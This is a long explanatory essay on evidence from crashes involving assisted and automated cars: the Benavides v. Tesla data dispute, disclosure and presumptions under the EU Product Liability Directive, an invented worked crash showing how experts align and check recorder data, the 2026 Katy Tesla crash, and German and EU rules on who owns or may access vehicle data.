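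The plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' technical consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, opposed this and worked from a forensic copy instead. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, he found the data within minutes. The car had marked them for deletion, but they were still readable and included confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

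Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers since before the lawsuit began. It is still unclear why Tesla had not found the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a member of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deliberately deleted the copy in the central database. In Law360's account, as summarised by a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, Autopilot manager David Shoemaker said that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he did not know how or why.

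The plaintiffs asked the court to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat the defect as established. Judge Beth Bloom refused both requests in April 2025. She found too little evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy them, and the plaintiffs now had everything they needed three months before the planned trial. But she did find that Tesla had been negligent, and ordered it to pay the legal and expert costs reasonably related to obtaining and evaluating the snapshot and the video.

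At the trial, both sides relied on the recovered data. The augmented video showed the system detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres). At 62 mph, the car would cover 170 feet in less than two seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the data showed that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said the data showed that the system had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

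In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensatory damages at roughly 43 million of about 129 million dollars. The jury added 200 million dollars in punitive damages, which German courts do not award. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict significantly. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

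Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, and an association of property and casualty insurers joined it. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending after that filing. Florida's attorney general asked the court to overturn the verdict or, if it upheld Tesla's liability, to cut or remove the punitive damages.

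CleanTechnica (2025) quotes a harsher finding from a separate Florida case. In an order of 23 October 2025, the judge found that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard for two disclosure orders from 2023. Tesla did not produce 123,000 pages of reports, photographs, videos and testing documents until July 2025.

The Benavides plaintiffs could not have proved that Tesla had the snapshot if the police had not kept the car's computers for five years. After the verdict, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advised Tesla owners to ask their insurers to hold a written-off car until the cause of the crash is known. Keeping the car may not be enough for newer models. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened its access controls so much that he could not recover the data from a similar crash today.

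### Disclosure under the new product liability rules

In Germany, Section 63a(3) would not have helped the Benavides plaintiffs, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system and the snapshot contained far more than the data listed in Section 63a(1). They could have asked for an order under the Code of Civil Procedure, but Tesla would presumably have given the same answer.

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 gives claimants a stronger right to evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a compensation claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must take account of trade secrets and other legitimate interests.

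The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Such an order could have helped the Benavides plaintiffs, who complained that Tesla had supplied some data in an unsearchable and unusable format. According to the Directive's recitals, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying available evidence. A claimant could argue that this covers a video made from a snapshot.

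The manufacturer can also ask for evidence it needs to defend itself. If the woman in a newer saloon sued the manufacturer, she might have to disclose phone records that could show what she was doing when the system prompted her to take over.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, but requires the court to presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required under Article 9
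- the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm suffered
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances caused the damage

If a car hit a clearly visible, stationary van while its log showed the system in control, the claimant could argue that the crash was an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer might reply that the van had cut in too late for any driver to stop. A missing recorder may also help the claimant, because under the recitals a product without legally required logging equipment breaches mandatory safety requirements.

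The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. Under the recitals, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to show this difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The Directive's presumption for failing to disclose evidence does not require bad faith, so a negligent failure could be enough to shift the burden of proof. Judge Bloom, by contrast, refused to treat the defect as established because Tesla's failure had not been shown to be wilful. Under the Directive, the claimant would still have to satisfy the court that the manufacturer had the evidence, which the Benavides plaintiffs could not have done until they read the car's own copy.

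Germany cannot make the disclosure duty or the presumptions stricter or more lenient in its new Product Liability Act, because the Directive fully harmonises them. German courts will still have to decide how much evidence makes a claim plausible and how to fit the new duty into a procedural system that has no general duty of disclosure.

Claimants have to sue before they can use Article 9, and in Germany the losing side normally pays both sides' legal costs. The van driver would therefore take on a financial risk before seeing the manufacturer's data. Article 9 also applies only to product liability claims, so it does not help him get the log from a keeper. A person who has taken over an injured party's claim can use Article 9 too, which should help health insurers and, to the extent that the claim passes to them, motor insurers seeking recourse.

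The woman's car came onto the market before the new rules, so neither the disclosure duty nor the presumptions apply to it. Anyone who wants the manufacturer's server data about the car must still identify that data and persuade a court to order its production under the Code of Civil Procedure.

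## How an expert reads the record: a worked crash

The crash in this section and its figures are invented. A car with an automated driving function is travelling along an autobahn at a steady 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, when it runs into the back of a lorry and injures the lorry's driver. The car's driving mode recorder has logged a takeover request at 14:03:10, a takeover by steering at 14:03:17 and a collision at 14:03:19. The lorry driver says his lorry had broken down and had been stationary in the lane for several minutes. The car's driver says the lorry pulled out from the hard shoulder just in front of him.

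### Copying the data without changing them

An expert can read a recorder by switching on the ignition and connecting to the diagnostic socket, or by removing the memory chip and reading it away from the car. Böhm (2021), an accident analyst at DEKRA, explains the trade-off in the dissertation *Methoden zur Extraktion und Verwendung von Systemkamera- und Sensor(fusions)-Daten für die Verkehrsunfallrekonstruktion*. Reading through the socket also captures data that a control unit holds only in temporary memory. Reading the chip separately loses those data but is much less likely to alter the evidence by accident.

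When Böhm removed a chip, he made an exact duplicate of its contents and then worked only on a write-protected copy. An expert can also calculate a hash value, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If the value is in the report, the other side can check years later that it has the same file. The report should also list everyone who had the car or the control unit, and the tools and software versions the expert used.

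Böhm recommends disconnecting both the 12-volt and high-voltage batteries at the scene as soon as possible. This reduces the risk of fire and stops the car from sending data or receiving remote changes, but it also erases any data in temporary memory.

A garage readout can also pass data to the manufacturer. In a fatal autobahn crash that Böhm investigated, a BMW dealer's diagnostic tool collected data in the background and sent them to BMW, and the mechanic had no control over this. The custody record should mention the manufacturer's copy.

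### Putting the records on one timeline

The event data recorder (EDR) counts time back from the impact, while the driving mode log uses clock time in whole seconds. The expert can line up the two files using the collision, which appears in both. It is time zero in the EDR file and 14:03:19 in the log, so the EDR's five seconds of data begin at 14:03:14.

| Clock time | Driving mode log | EDR | Distance to the point of impact |
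|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | Takeover request, "unplanned event" | No data | 216 m |
| 14:03:14 | No entry | Recording begins, 90 km/h | 116 m |
| 14:03:17 | Driver takes over by steering | Steering wheel turns, 90 km/h | 41 m |
| 14:03:17.5 | No entry | Brake pedal pressed, 90 km/h | 29 m |
| 14:03:19 | Collision | 47 km/h | 0 m |

At 25 metres per second, the car covers 175 metres in the seven seconds between the request and the takeover. It travels another 12.5 metres before the driver brakes. If he brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a second and a half, the car covers a further 28.5 metres and hits the lorry at 13 metres per second, or 47 km/h.

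The time stamps in the table show only whole seconds, so an event logged at 14:03:10 may have happened at any moment from then until just before 14:03:11. The same applies to the takeover. The driver may therefore have taken anywhere from just over six seconds to just under eight to take over, and the car may have covered between 150 and 200 metres in that time.

The steady speed is also partly an assumption. The EDR shows 90 km/h from 14:03:14 but does not cover the first four seconds after the request. An expert can check the speed using the log's satellite positions for the request and the takeover. If each position is accurate to about five metres, the distance between them is accurate to about ten. Measuring 175 metres between them on the map would be good evidence that the speed was steady.

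Other sources have their own clocks. A manufacturer's server may use universal time, which is two hours behind German summer time. If a dashcam in a following car shows the collision at 14:04:02, its clock is 43 seconds ahead, and the expert can subtract the difference. But the difference changes over time if one clock runs faster than the other, so the expert needs to check it against a second event that both devices recorded, such as the two cars passing under a bridge.

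Some control units do not record the time of day. In Böhm's BMW case, the airbag unit timed the crash at 12 minutes and 36 seconds after the last engine start. The time of day, 23:33:50, came from the car's automatic emergency call. The unit's count of engine starts was the same for both of the car's impacts and had not risen since, which linked the data to that journey.

### Checking the timeline against the physical evidence

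*A comprehensive accident investigation system for assisted driving vehicles* divides a reconstruction into the road scene, the movement of the vehicle, and the commands that the system and the driver gave. The recorders supply much of the information about movement and commands. The expert still needs tyre marks, damage and video to reconstruct the scene and to check the other two parts.

Tyre marks are less useful than they used to be, because modern cars often leave none before a collision. Böhm says a drone or laser survey of the scene is accurate to about one centimetre, but he regularly has to allow a margin of 10 per cent either way when he calculates a collision speed from such evidence, because nobody knows the exact condition of the tyres, suspension and road surface.

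The expert can also use the vehicles' weights to check the recorded speed. Suppose the car weighs two tonnes and the lorry twelve. If the lorry was standing still and the car did not bounce back, the car lost 12/14 of its speed in the collision. The EDR shows a loss of 41 km/h, so the car hit the lorry at about 48 km/h, which is close to the recorded 47 km/h.

Both figures have a margin of error. Böhm cites American research in which the recorded change in speed was generally within 5 km/h of the true value in collisions of this severity. The impact speed was therefore between about 42 and 54 km/h. European tests found that the speed reading can be wrong by 10 per cent or more when a car brakes into a collision, which gives a range of at least 42 to 52 km/h. The two ranges agree well, so the file is probably sound. But they also allow for a lorry creeping out of the hard shoulder at up to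 about 10 km/h, so the calculation does not show which driver is telling the truth.

In *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles*, Böhm, Kubjatko and colleagues (2020) describe a real collision between a car and a motorcycle at a junction with a 30 km/h limit. The researchers could estimate the motorcycle's speed from how far its rider was thrown, but only to within 10 km/h either way. Prosecutors then obtained the videos that the car had sent to its manufacturer. These confirmed that the rider was speeding. They also showed that a passing Volkswagen had blocked the car driver's view, which a record of speed or braking could not have shown.

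The accuracy of a speed estimate from video depends on the method. Böhm describes one analysis of police dashcam footage that used two positions of an oncoming car and gave a speed of 118.6 km/h, with a margin of 5.3 km/h. Another method, which matched many positions to a computer model, was off by an average of 0.24 km/h in a test using a camera with a very regular frame rate. If a camera skips frames, the car appears to move faster than it did.

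### Three readings of the same nine seconds

**The driver reacted too late.** On this reading, the stationary lorry was in plain view, the system gave enough warning, and the driver took seven seconds to do what the law required without delay. If he had reacted one second earlier, he could have stopped in time. He would have had 66 metres instead of 41 and would have needed about 52, even with the same half-second between steering and braking.

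His lawyer can answer that he was still within the ten seconds the UN rules normally allow. A court need not accept ten seconds as the measure of a prompt takeover, but the rule makes seven seconds look less careless. Cabin camera footage would help show whether he was asleep or putting away a laptop, and his phone records might show what he was doing.

Experts usually judge reactions by figures from manual driving, where a driver normally starts to steer 0.6 to 1.2 seconds after an urgent and surprising event. Paula, Bauder and colleagues tested whether these figures hold when a Level 2 system is steering (*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 2023). They put 32 people in a driving simulator in Ingolstadt and let the system run wide in a bend, towards an oncoming car. Of the 31 who had the system switched on, none stayed in the lane. They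 took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because some first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

The participants were aged 24 to 46, had no other task and had to supervise the system, so these figures are close to the best case. A Level 3 driver will probably need longer, though the study does not show how much longer. Its results are enough to show that an expert should not apply reaction times from manual driving to a Level 3 driver.

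If the court accepts that he was too slow, the presumption of fault against him stands. The lorry driver can also claim uncapped damages for negligence, and the insurer has no claim against the manufacturer.

**The request came too late.** It came nine seconds before the impact. If the system was set to wait the usual ten seconds before stopping the car, it would have begun to stop it at 14:03:20, one second after the collision. This suggests the system had not recognised the lorry as an obstacle when it issued the request, or had recognised it too late.

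The manufacturer might reply that the system would have made an emergency stop. At full braking the car needed about 39 metres to stop, and it was 41 metres away when the driver took over. He may have switched the system off just before it would have braked. The two-metre difference is far smaller than the errors in the timeline, so no calculation from these two files can settle the point.

The system's list of detected objects and its planned braking could settle the question, and the front camera would show when the lorry came into view. If those data are missing, the expert can drive an identical car past a similar obstacle at the same place. American investigators ran a comparable test after a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, taking an identical car to the scene to see which assistance functions a driver could switch on there (NTSB, 2021).

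If the request came too late, the driver can probably clear himself. The keeper remains strictly liable, most likely up to the higher cap. The insurer can try to recover its payment from the manufacturer, but it must prove a defect, and the late request would be its main evidence.

**Neither the driver nor the system was at fault.** The system may have issued the takeover request in good time because of heavy rain ahead, and the lorry may then have pulled out three seconds before the impact. The log entry "unplanned event" fits rain and a lorry equally well. The best evidence would be the lorry's digital tachograph, which stores its speed second by second. If it shows that the lorry had been stationary for five minutes, the car driver's account is wrong.

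If the lorry did pull out, its keeper will have to bear most or all of the loss. The car's keeper could even plead against the lorry's keeper that the accident was unavoidable. The seven seconds would also matter to that plea, because an exceptionally careful driver might have taken over sooner.

If nobody can obtain the further data, the burden of proof decides the case. The presumption of fault against the driver stands because he cannot disprove it, and the insurer bears the cost because it cannot prove a defect. This outcome is almost as good for the manufacturer as a finding against the driver.

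### When "on" or "off" is misleading

The automated system had been off for two seconds at the moment of impact. An expert who reported only that would be correct, but would leave out most of what the court needs to know. If the system had instead handed over one second before impact, the car would have been 25 metres from the lorry. At the reaction times from the Ingolstadt simulator, it would have travelled 30 to 44 metres before the driver began to steer. The report should therefore cover the whole approach. The American road safety regulator similarly requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

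A logged takeover does not prove a real one either. Böhm points out that the log records events that meet the system's definition of a takeover, while what matters is whether the driver actually took control and was able to. A driver who wakes with a start and pulls at the wheel may produce the same entry as one who has looked at the road and decided to steer.

Braking also does not prove that the driver braked. When Bauder, Paula and colleagues (2024) ignored takeover requests from the Level 2 systems in a Tesla Model 3 and a Volkswagen ID.4, the cars braked by themselves, hard enough to risk a collision with the traffic behind. An expert has to compare the speed with the position of the brake pedal to tell whether the driver or the car braked.

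### The Texas crash of June 2026

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight on at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in her front room. According to Fortune (2026), the driver told police that the self-driving software was on.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its preliminary findings on 15 July. Its report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that the driver had engaged the software Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But data from the car indicated that he had overridden it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit.

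A record that showed only whether the software was on would have supported the driver, but the pedal data counted against him. Despite its name, the software is a Level 2 driver assistance system, so he was responsible for the driving throughout. In Germany, the pedal data would have had to come from the EDR or the manufacturer.

The same thing could happen in a Level 3 car. Under the UN rules, pressing the accelerator counts as a takeover only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. If he isn't, the log might show no takeover, and only the EDR would show that he pressed the pedal.

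The board also had security camera footage, which confirmed the car's path but could not show the pedal. Tesla had made its own reading public much earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that three days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the speed as 73 mph and wrote that the accelerator was still down after the impact. The board's findings are consistent with this, but Tesla is a party to the investigation, and the preliminary report does not identify who decoded the data.

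Pedal data also cannot show why somebody pressed the pedal. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the driver said that he had passed out, while his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". An unconscious driver and an impatient one could both press the accelerator to the floor. In Germany the keeper would be liable either way, but the driver's negligence would depend on why he pressed the pedal. The board is still investigating the probable cause, although The Next Web's summary states that the board blamed the driver and not the software.

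A driver's failure to press the accelerator can be just as hard to interpret. In the second part of their simulator study, Paula and colleagues made the car brake for an obstacle that was not in its path, with a truck close behind. The correct response was to override the braking by accelerating, but 25 of the 32 participants did not manage to do so. Half of the group had read instructions based on real car manuals beforehand. A record that shows no pressure on the accelerator in such a crash is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

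### Data that only the manufacturer can decode

In the BMW case, the manufacturer's report gave the collision speed as 232.421875 km/h. The six decimal places are not evidence of accuracy. BMW explained that the car had calculated the speed from the average rotation of its wheels, and that the value could be 20 milliseconds old. Böhm asked several times in writing for a margin of error, but the company could not give him one.

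He also needed three levels of access to read the airbag unit. A garage could see some of the data, BMW could see more, and only the supplier, Bosch, could see everything. The unit had counted 373 earlier events that almost set off the airbags, but it had room for only five events in total, so details survived for just three of the earlier ones. Nobody could extract anything useful from the unit that controlled the brakes and stability system.

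Böhm had a rare chance to check a manufacturer's figures after a Tesla Model S collided with an oncoming Volkswagen on a German country road. At the time, European experts could download only raw code from the car's EDR and had to send it to Tesla for decoding. Böhm worked out how to decode it himself by studying published reports. He found a collision speed of 56.0 km/h, an accelerator position of 14 per cent and a steering wheel angle of 12.6 degrees to the left.

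Tesla gave investigators almost the same speed, 56.3 km/h, and the same accelerator position, but no steering angle. The angle mattered because they wanted to know whether Autopilot had steered the car into the other lane. Tesla said the car did not have the Autopilot option and had sent very little data. Tesla's figures were right, and Böhm does not show that it was hiding anything. But he could tell the figures were incomplete only because he had decoded the file himself. By the end of 2021 he had not fully decoded the more detailed snapshots from the Autopilot computer.

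An expert who depends on a manufacturer to decode the data should therefore ask for the decoded report, with a definition and margin of error for each value. The expert should also ask for the raw file, because another expert may later be able to decode what the first could not.

### Tampering

A hash value proves that nobody has changed a file since the expert copied it, but it does not reveal earlier changes. The best protection against those is to compare records that different people control. If the lorry's tachograph, the car's EDR and the manufacturer's server all agree, a forger would have had to alter all three in the same way.

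The BMW investigation shows how such a comparison works, although the driver had altered the engine software, not the crash data. Files on his phone contained tuning app settings, including a top speed of 350 km/h instead of the standard 250. Böhm found matching changes in the engine control unit, so the two sets of data corroborated each other.

*Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Meamari and Shen, 2018) proposes creating independent records of a crash automatically. Nearby vehicles would record their own observations, and a randomly chosen group of other vehicles in the same mobile phone cell would check all the records and store them with an authority. If one car reported a speed of 20 mph and three others had measured a higher speed, investigators would know that its record was wrong. The paper describes a design and not a working system, and on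 an empty road the only recorded data would still come from the vehicles that crashed.

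## Who owns the recorded data

Under German property law, the saloon's memory chip has an owner, but the driving mode log stored on it does not. That law covers physical objects, which two people cannot each have in full. When an expert copies the log, the expert and the original holder both have all of it.

### Property in the chip

Section 90 of the Civil Code (BGB) defines things as physical objects only. Section 903 lets the owner of a thing do as he likes with it and exclude others from it, subject to the law and other people's rights. The saloon's legal owner therefore owns the control unit and the chip inside it, but neither section applies to the data stored on the chip. According to *Rechtsfragen der digitalisierten Wirtschaft* (2019), a position paper from the digital industry association Bitkom, general law covers data only indirectly, through personality rights, intellectual property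 and ownership of the storage medium.

In 2015, the Federal Court of Justice ruled on a dispute over taped interviews for Helmut Kohl's memoirs. It held that the right to a recording's contents follows different rules from ownership of the medium, and that the former chancellor had not become the owner of the tapes by speaking on them. Kohl still got the tapes because of his arrangement with the journalist who had recorded them.

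The owner of a car can stop strangers from plugging a data reader into it, and can claim damages if a garage carelessly wipes the recorder's memory chip. She has no such claim if the manufacturer deletes the copy on its own server. A driver who leases the car does not own the chip either.

Where no special rule applies, data from machines go to whoever can store, process, sell or delete them. For cars, this is usually the manufacturer, according to the *Bericht vom 15. Mai 2017* (2017) by the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the state justice ministers. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that EDR data generally "belongs" to the driver or keeper, which is wrong as a statement of property law.

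### What the law offers instead of ownership

The working group called the existing protection a patchwork, though one it considered sufficiently complete.

Under section 303a of the Criminal Code, unlawfully deleting, suppressing or altering data is punishable by up to two years in prison, but the section does not specify to whom the data must belong. Courts tend to decide this by who caused the data to be saved. In 2014 the Higher Regional Court of Naumburg assigned a speed camera's readings to the authority that operated the camera rather than the company that built it. On the same reasoning, the car's keeper has a better claim to its log than the manufacturer does.

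Section 303a is of little use against a keeper who wipes her own log. Section 274 may fit better, because it covers deleting data that matter as evidence if the offender had no exclusive right to dispose of them and meant to harm someone else. The van driver could argue that the keeper's right was not exclusive, because Section 63a(3) of the Road Traffic Act requires her to have the relevant entries passed on to him.

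The Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The software that recognises a van should qualify, but the time of a single takeover request is unlikely to. The Act also allows people to examine and take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they have agreed not to, so it generally does not stop an expert from decoding a recorder with the owner's permission.

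Under Section 87a of the Copyright Act, a company that invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from extracting large parts of it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2004 that money spent on creating the data does not count. Lawyers could still argue about whether a car creates its measurements or merely collects them. The EU Data Act ended that argument for connected products within its scope by excluding their data from this right.

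Contracts can regulate almost anything, but they bind only the people who sign them. German courts can strike out unfair standard terms, which doesn't help the van driver, who has no contract with the saloon's manufacturer.

| Protection | Keeper | Driver | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property in the storage medium | Control over the car's memory, if the keeper also owns the car | None, unless the car is hers | Control over its own servers |
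| Criminal law | Probably protects the log in the car | Possibly, because her driving produced the entries | Protects the server copy |
| Trade secrets | Little, apart from a fleet's business data | None | Software and some analyses |
| Database right | None in practice | None in practice | None for data covered by the Data Act |
| Contract | The terms of the purchase or lease | Perhaps her employment or rental contract | Terms it has usually written itself |

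These rules mostly help people who already have the data to keep others away from them. They give an injured stranger no way in.

### The proposal for a property right in mobility data

In 2015 the conference of state justice ministers, the Justizministerkonferenz, set up the working group and asked it to consider an absolute right in data, one that holds against everyone, as property does. Twelve states and the federal justice ministry took part.

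The federal transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, wanted the law to treat data like physical things so that people could trade them, according to Reto Hilty's critical guest article in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Daten zu verkaufen* (2017). Jentzsch explains in *Dateneigentum* (2018) that the government hoped to keep digital business from moving abroad.

His ministry commissioned a study, *"Eigentumsordnung" für Mobilitätsdaten?*, and presented it on 2 August 2017. In a later reply to a freedom of information request, the ministry said that it had coordinated the study closely with its authors in meetings without minutes (BMVI, 2018). The study was also the basis for the ministry's strategy paper, although the paper came out first.

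Even so, the study avoided taking a clear position, according to the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), which reviewed it in *Verbraucher als „Eigentümer“ von Mobilitätsdaten?* (2017). The study drafted a provision and then listed objections to it. The federation praised the overview of the legal debate but complained that the study found economic potential in new rights for companies while denying the people behind the data anything like ownership. The study's legal conclusions also did not distinguish between driver, passenger, keeper and legal owner, who may be four different people.

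The justice ministers' working group had already rejected a new property right in data in May. It argued that property rights restrict competition and access to information, so a new one has to bring a demonstrable benefit, such as investment in data that would not otherwise happen. It saw no sign that investment was lacking, since the big data sector was growing by 40 per cent a year without one.

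It also considered several ways of choosing an owner and found that none worked in every case. One was to give the data to whoever caused the recording. In a modern combine harvester, which logs soil quality and yields while it works, that would be the driver, who may be working part-time for a contractor and have no interest in the data. Another was to give the data to whoever owns the storage medium. But a car's sensor data may be stored in the car, with the telecoms company that transmits them, on the manufacturer's server and on a garage's computer, and any of these parties may also use a cloud provider.

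In the Justizministerkonferenz's *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“* (2017), which the justice ministers welcomed in June 2017, the working group preferred to leave the data with whoever has them and to correct bad results through data protection, competition and contract law. According to the Justizministerkonferenz's *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“* (2019), the ministers also saw no reason to create a right weaker than ownership in machine-generated data, similar to the rights that protect databases.

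The working group's reasoning is convincing when applied to trade, but much less so when applied to crashes. Manufacturers record data whether or not anyone owns them, so incentives are irrelevant to the van driver's case. Contract and competition law do not help him either, because he is neither a customer nor a competitor.

By 2018 a property right in data had few supporters. The Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb's *Arguments Against "Data Ownership"* (2017) noted that large parts of industry rejected it too. *Datenbesitz statt Dateneigentum* ("Data Possession Instead of Data Ownership", 2019) reported that demands for legislation continued.

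The idea came back briefly in early 2021, when a draft of the act on autonomous driving named the keeper, and in some cases the driver, as the person entitled to the vehicle's data. The draft also barred manufacturers from demanding exclusive access in their sales contracts, according to Freshfields' *Amendments to Germany's laws on autonomous driving* (2021). The Bundestag passed Section 1g without either rule. In its data strategy of the same period, the federal government explicitly rejected data ownership and called for fair access.

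### Keeper, manufacturer or nobody

The argument for giving the data to the car's keeper is that it would not exist without the person who runs the car and pays for it. The legal scholar Herbert Zech, whom the working group discusses, would normally assign a machine's data to its economic operator, who maintains the sensors and bears the costs. Rödl's *Innovationspapier zur automatisierten und fahrerlosen Personenbeförderung* (2021), written for the association of German transport companies, applies the same reasoning to driverless buses, arguing that a bus company should not have to buy back from the manufacturer the data its own vehicles have produced. Karl-Heinz Fezer's *Repräsentatives Dateneigentum* (2018) goes beyond vehicles and argues that citizens should have a right of ownership in the data their behaviour generates.

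The keeper could enforce such a right against a manufacturer that ignores her, but she could also sell it. The vzbv calls it an illusion that consumers could negotiate a fair price for their data with a company. The standard terms for a new saloon would probably transfer the buyer's rights to the manufacturer, which would then have legal title to the data as well as actual control of it. Even if Parliament forbade the transfer, an owner may normally destroy her property or refuse to show it to anyone, so after a crash the keeper could destroy or withhold data that might support the van driver's claim against her.

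The manufacturer has a claim to the data because it decided what to measure, built the recorder and pays for the servers. It is also responsible for the system's safety, and a fault that affects one car in ten thousand may be visible only in data from the whole fleet. Often only the manufacturer can interpret the recorded values. If everybody with an interest in the data had a say in how the car stored them, nobody could be held responsible for their security. The industry federation BDI told the European Commission that non-personal data needed no new rules on ownership or access, because individual contracts were sufficient in most cases.

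The scholar Becker proposed that the law assign machine data to the manufacturer. The working group replied that this would only strengthen the power manufacturers already have in practice. After a crash, manufacturers would use that power in disputes over their own liability. They also have commercial reasons to keep the data to themselves. According to the vzbv, for example, carmakers want accident data so they can direct drivers to their own authorised garages, while insurers want the same data so they can direct drivers to theirs.

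Nobody owns the recorded data. The Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb objects to comparing data with oil. People can use the same data many times, often for purposes nobody had foreseen, and assigning the data to one owner would rule out many of those uses from the start. Access rights can be fitted to each user's need. The van driver might get fifteen minutes of the log, a garage the fault codes and a researcher an anonymised file, without depriving the others.

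This leaves the manufacturer in possession of the data, and everyone else has to ask for it. People without a statutory right of access get nothing, and even those with one may have to sue. According to the working group, the Monopolies Commission, which advises the federal government on competition, therefore recommended clear absolute rights wherever possible. But the Commission conceded that economic analysis does not clearly show who should hold them.

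Access rights are a better solution than ownership for crash evidence. Ownership is mainly a right to exclude others, and everyone who might plausibly own the saloon's log has a reason to withhold it from somebody. German law already provides access rights under Section 63a(3), but only for the driving mode log.

### The EU Data Act

The EU also chose to regulate access to data rather than ownership. In January 2017 the Commission raised the possibility of a "data producer's right" for the owner or long-term user of a machine, but the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, contains no such right. The Act has applied directly in Germany since 12 September 2025. According to WIK's *Ökonomische Analyse des Data Act*, it aims to ease access to data that in practice is held by one company.

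The Act gives rights to the **user**, meaning whoever owns the connected product or has a temporary contractual right to use it, such as under a lease. A keeper will nearly always be a user. An employee who drives a company car normally is not, unless her contract gives her her own rights in the car. The **data holder** is usually the manufacturer.

The user can demand the data that the car's use generates, free of charge, without undue delay and in a machine-readable format. She can also have the manufacturer send the data to someone else, such as an insurer or an independent garage. The manufacturer may charge that recipient, but not the user, a reasonable fee. If the manufacturer wants to use non-personal data from the car for its own purposes, it needs a contract with her. This comes close to the keeper's position in the ownership debate, although here too the manufacturer will draft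 the contract.

The most useful provision for a claimant may be an easily overlooked one that requires sellers and lessors of connected products to say, before the contract is made, whether the product can store data on board or on a remote server and, where applicable, for how long. The papers for a car sold since September 2025 should therefore help to establish where its data is stored, a question that Section 63b of the Road Traffic Act has left open for nine years.

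The Act covers raw and pre-processed data but not what the manufacturer infers from them. Speed, pedal positions and the time of a takeover request should be covered. Camera images probably count as raw data, but the manufacturer will probably argue that the system's list of detected objects and its prediction of the van's movements are products of its own algorithms. If that is right, the Act would give the user the camera images of the van but not the data showing that the software mistook it for a bridge.

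#### When the manufacturer can refuse

The manufacturer cannot refuse to share data merely because it contains a trade secret. It must first try to agree on safeguards with the user, such as a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the secret data if they cannot agree or if the user breaks the agreement. It can refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards. It must give its reasons in writing and notify the responsible authority, and the user can complain to that authority or go to court.

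The parties can also restrict access by contract if it would undermine the security requirements the law sets for the product and seriously endanger people. Taylor Wessing reads the grounds for refusal narrowly and expects manufacturers to offer filtered data or secured access where they can. Detailed records from the driving computer might help someone hack a car, but a list of last month's takeover requests probably would not.

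The Commission has published guidance on how the Act applies to vehicle data. According to Taylor Wessing's summary, manufacturers should not use data minimisation as a pretext for withdrawing data that are technically easy to access. The guidance does not bind the courts, and many borderline cases remain unresolved.

#### Data that only a workshop can read

Some data, such as the EDR's file, stay in the car until a mechanic plugs in a reader. The Act's definition of product data includes data that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable through a physical connection, so the EDR's file is not excluded just because it can't be downloaded over the air.

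The manufacturer only has to supply "readily available" data, meaning data it already has or can lawfully obtain without disproportionate effort going beyond a simple operation. It can argue that it has never received the file and would need the car, a technician and a special tool to get it. The user can reply that the manufacturer designed the socket and that its authorised garages read such data every day. Taylor Wessing describes the point as disputed in practice.

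The user's argument is stronger for a connected car's driving mode log, if the car could send the log over its existing connection, than for an EDR that works entirely offline. Its strength also depends heavily on whether a court counts an authorised garage's work as the manufacturer's own effort.

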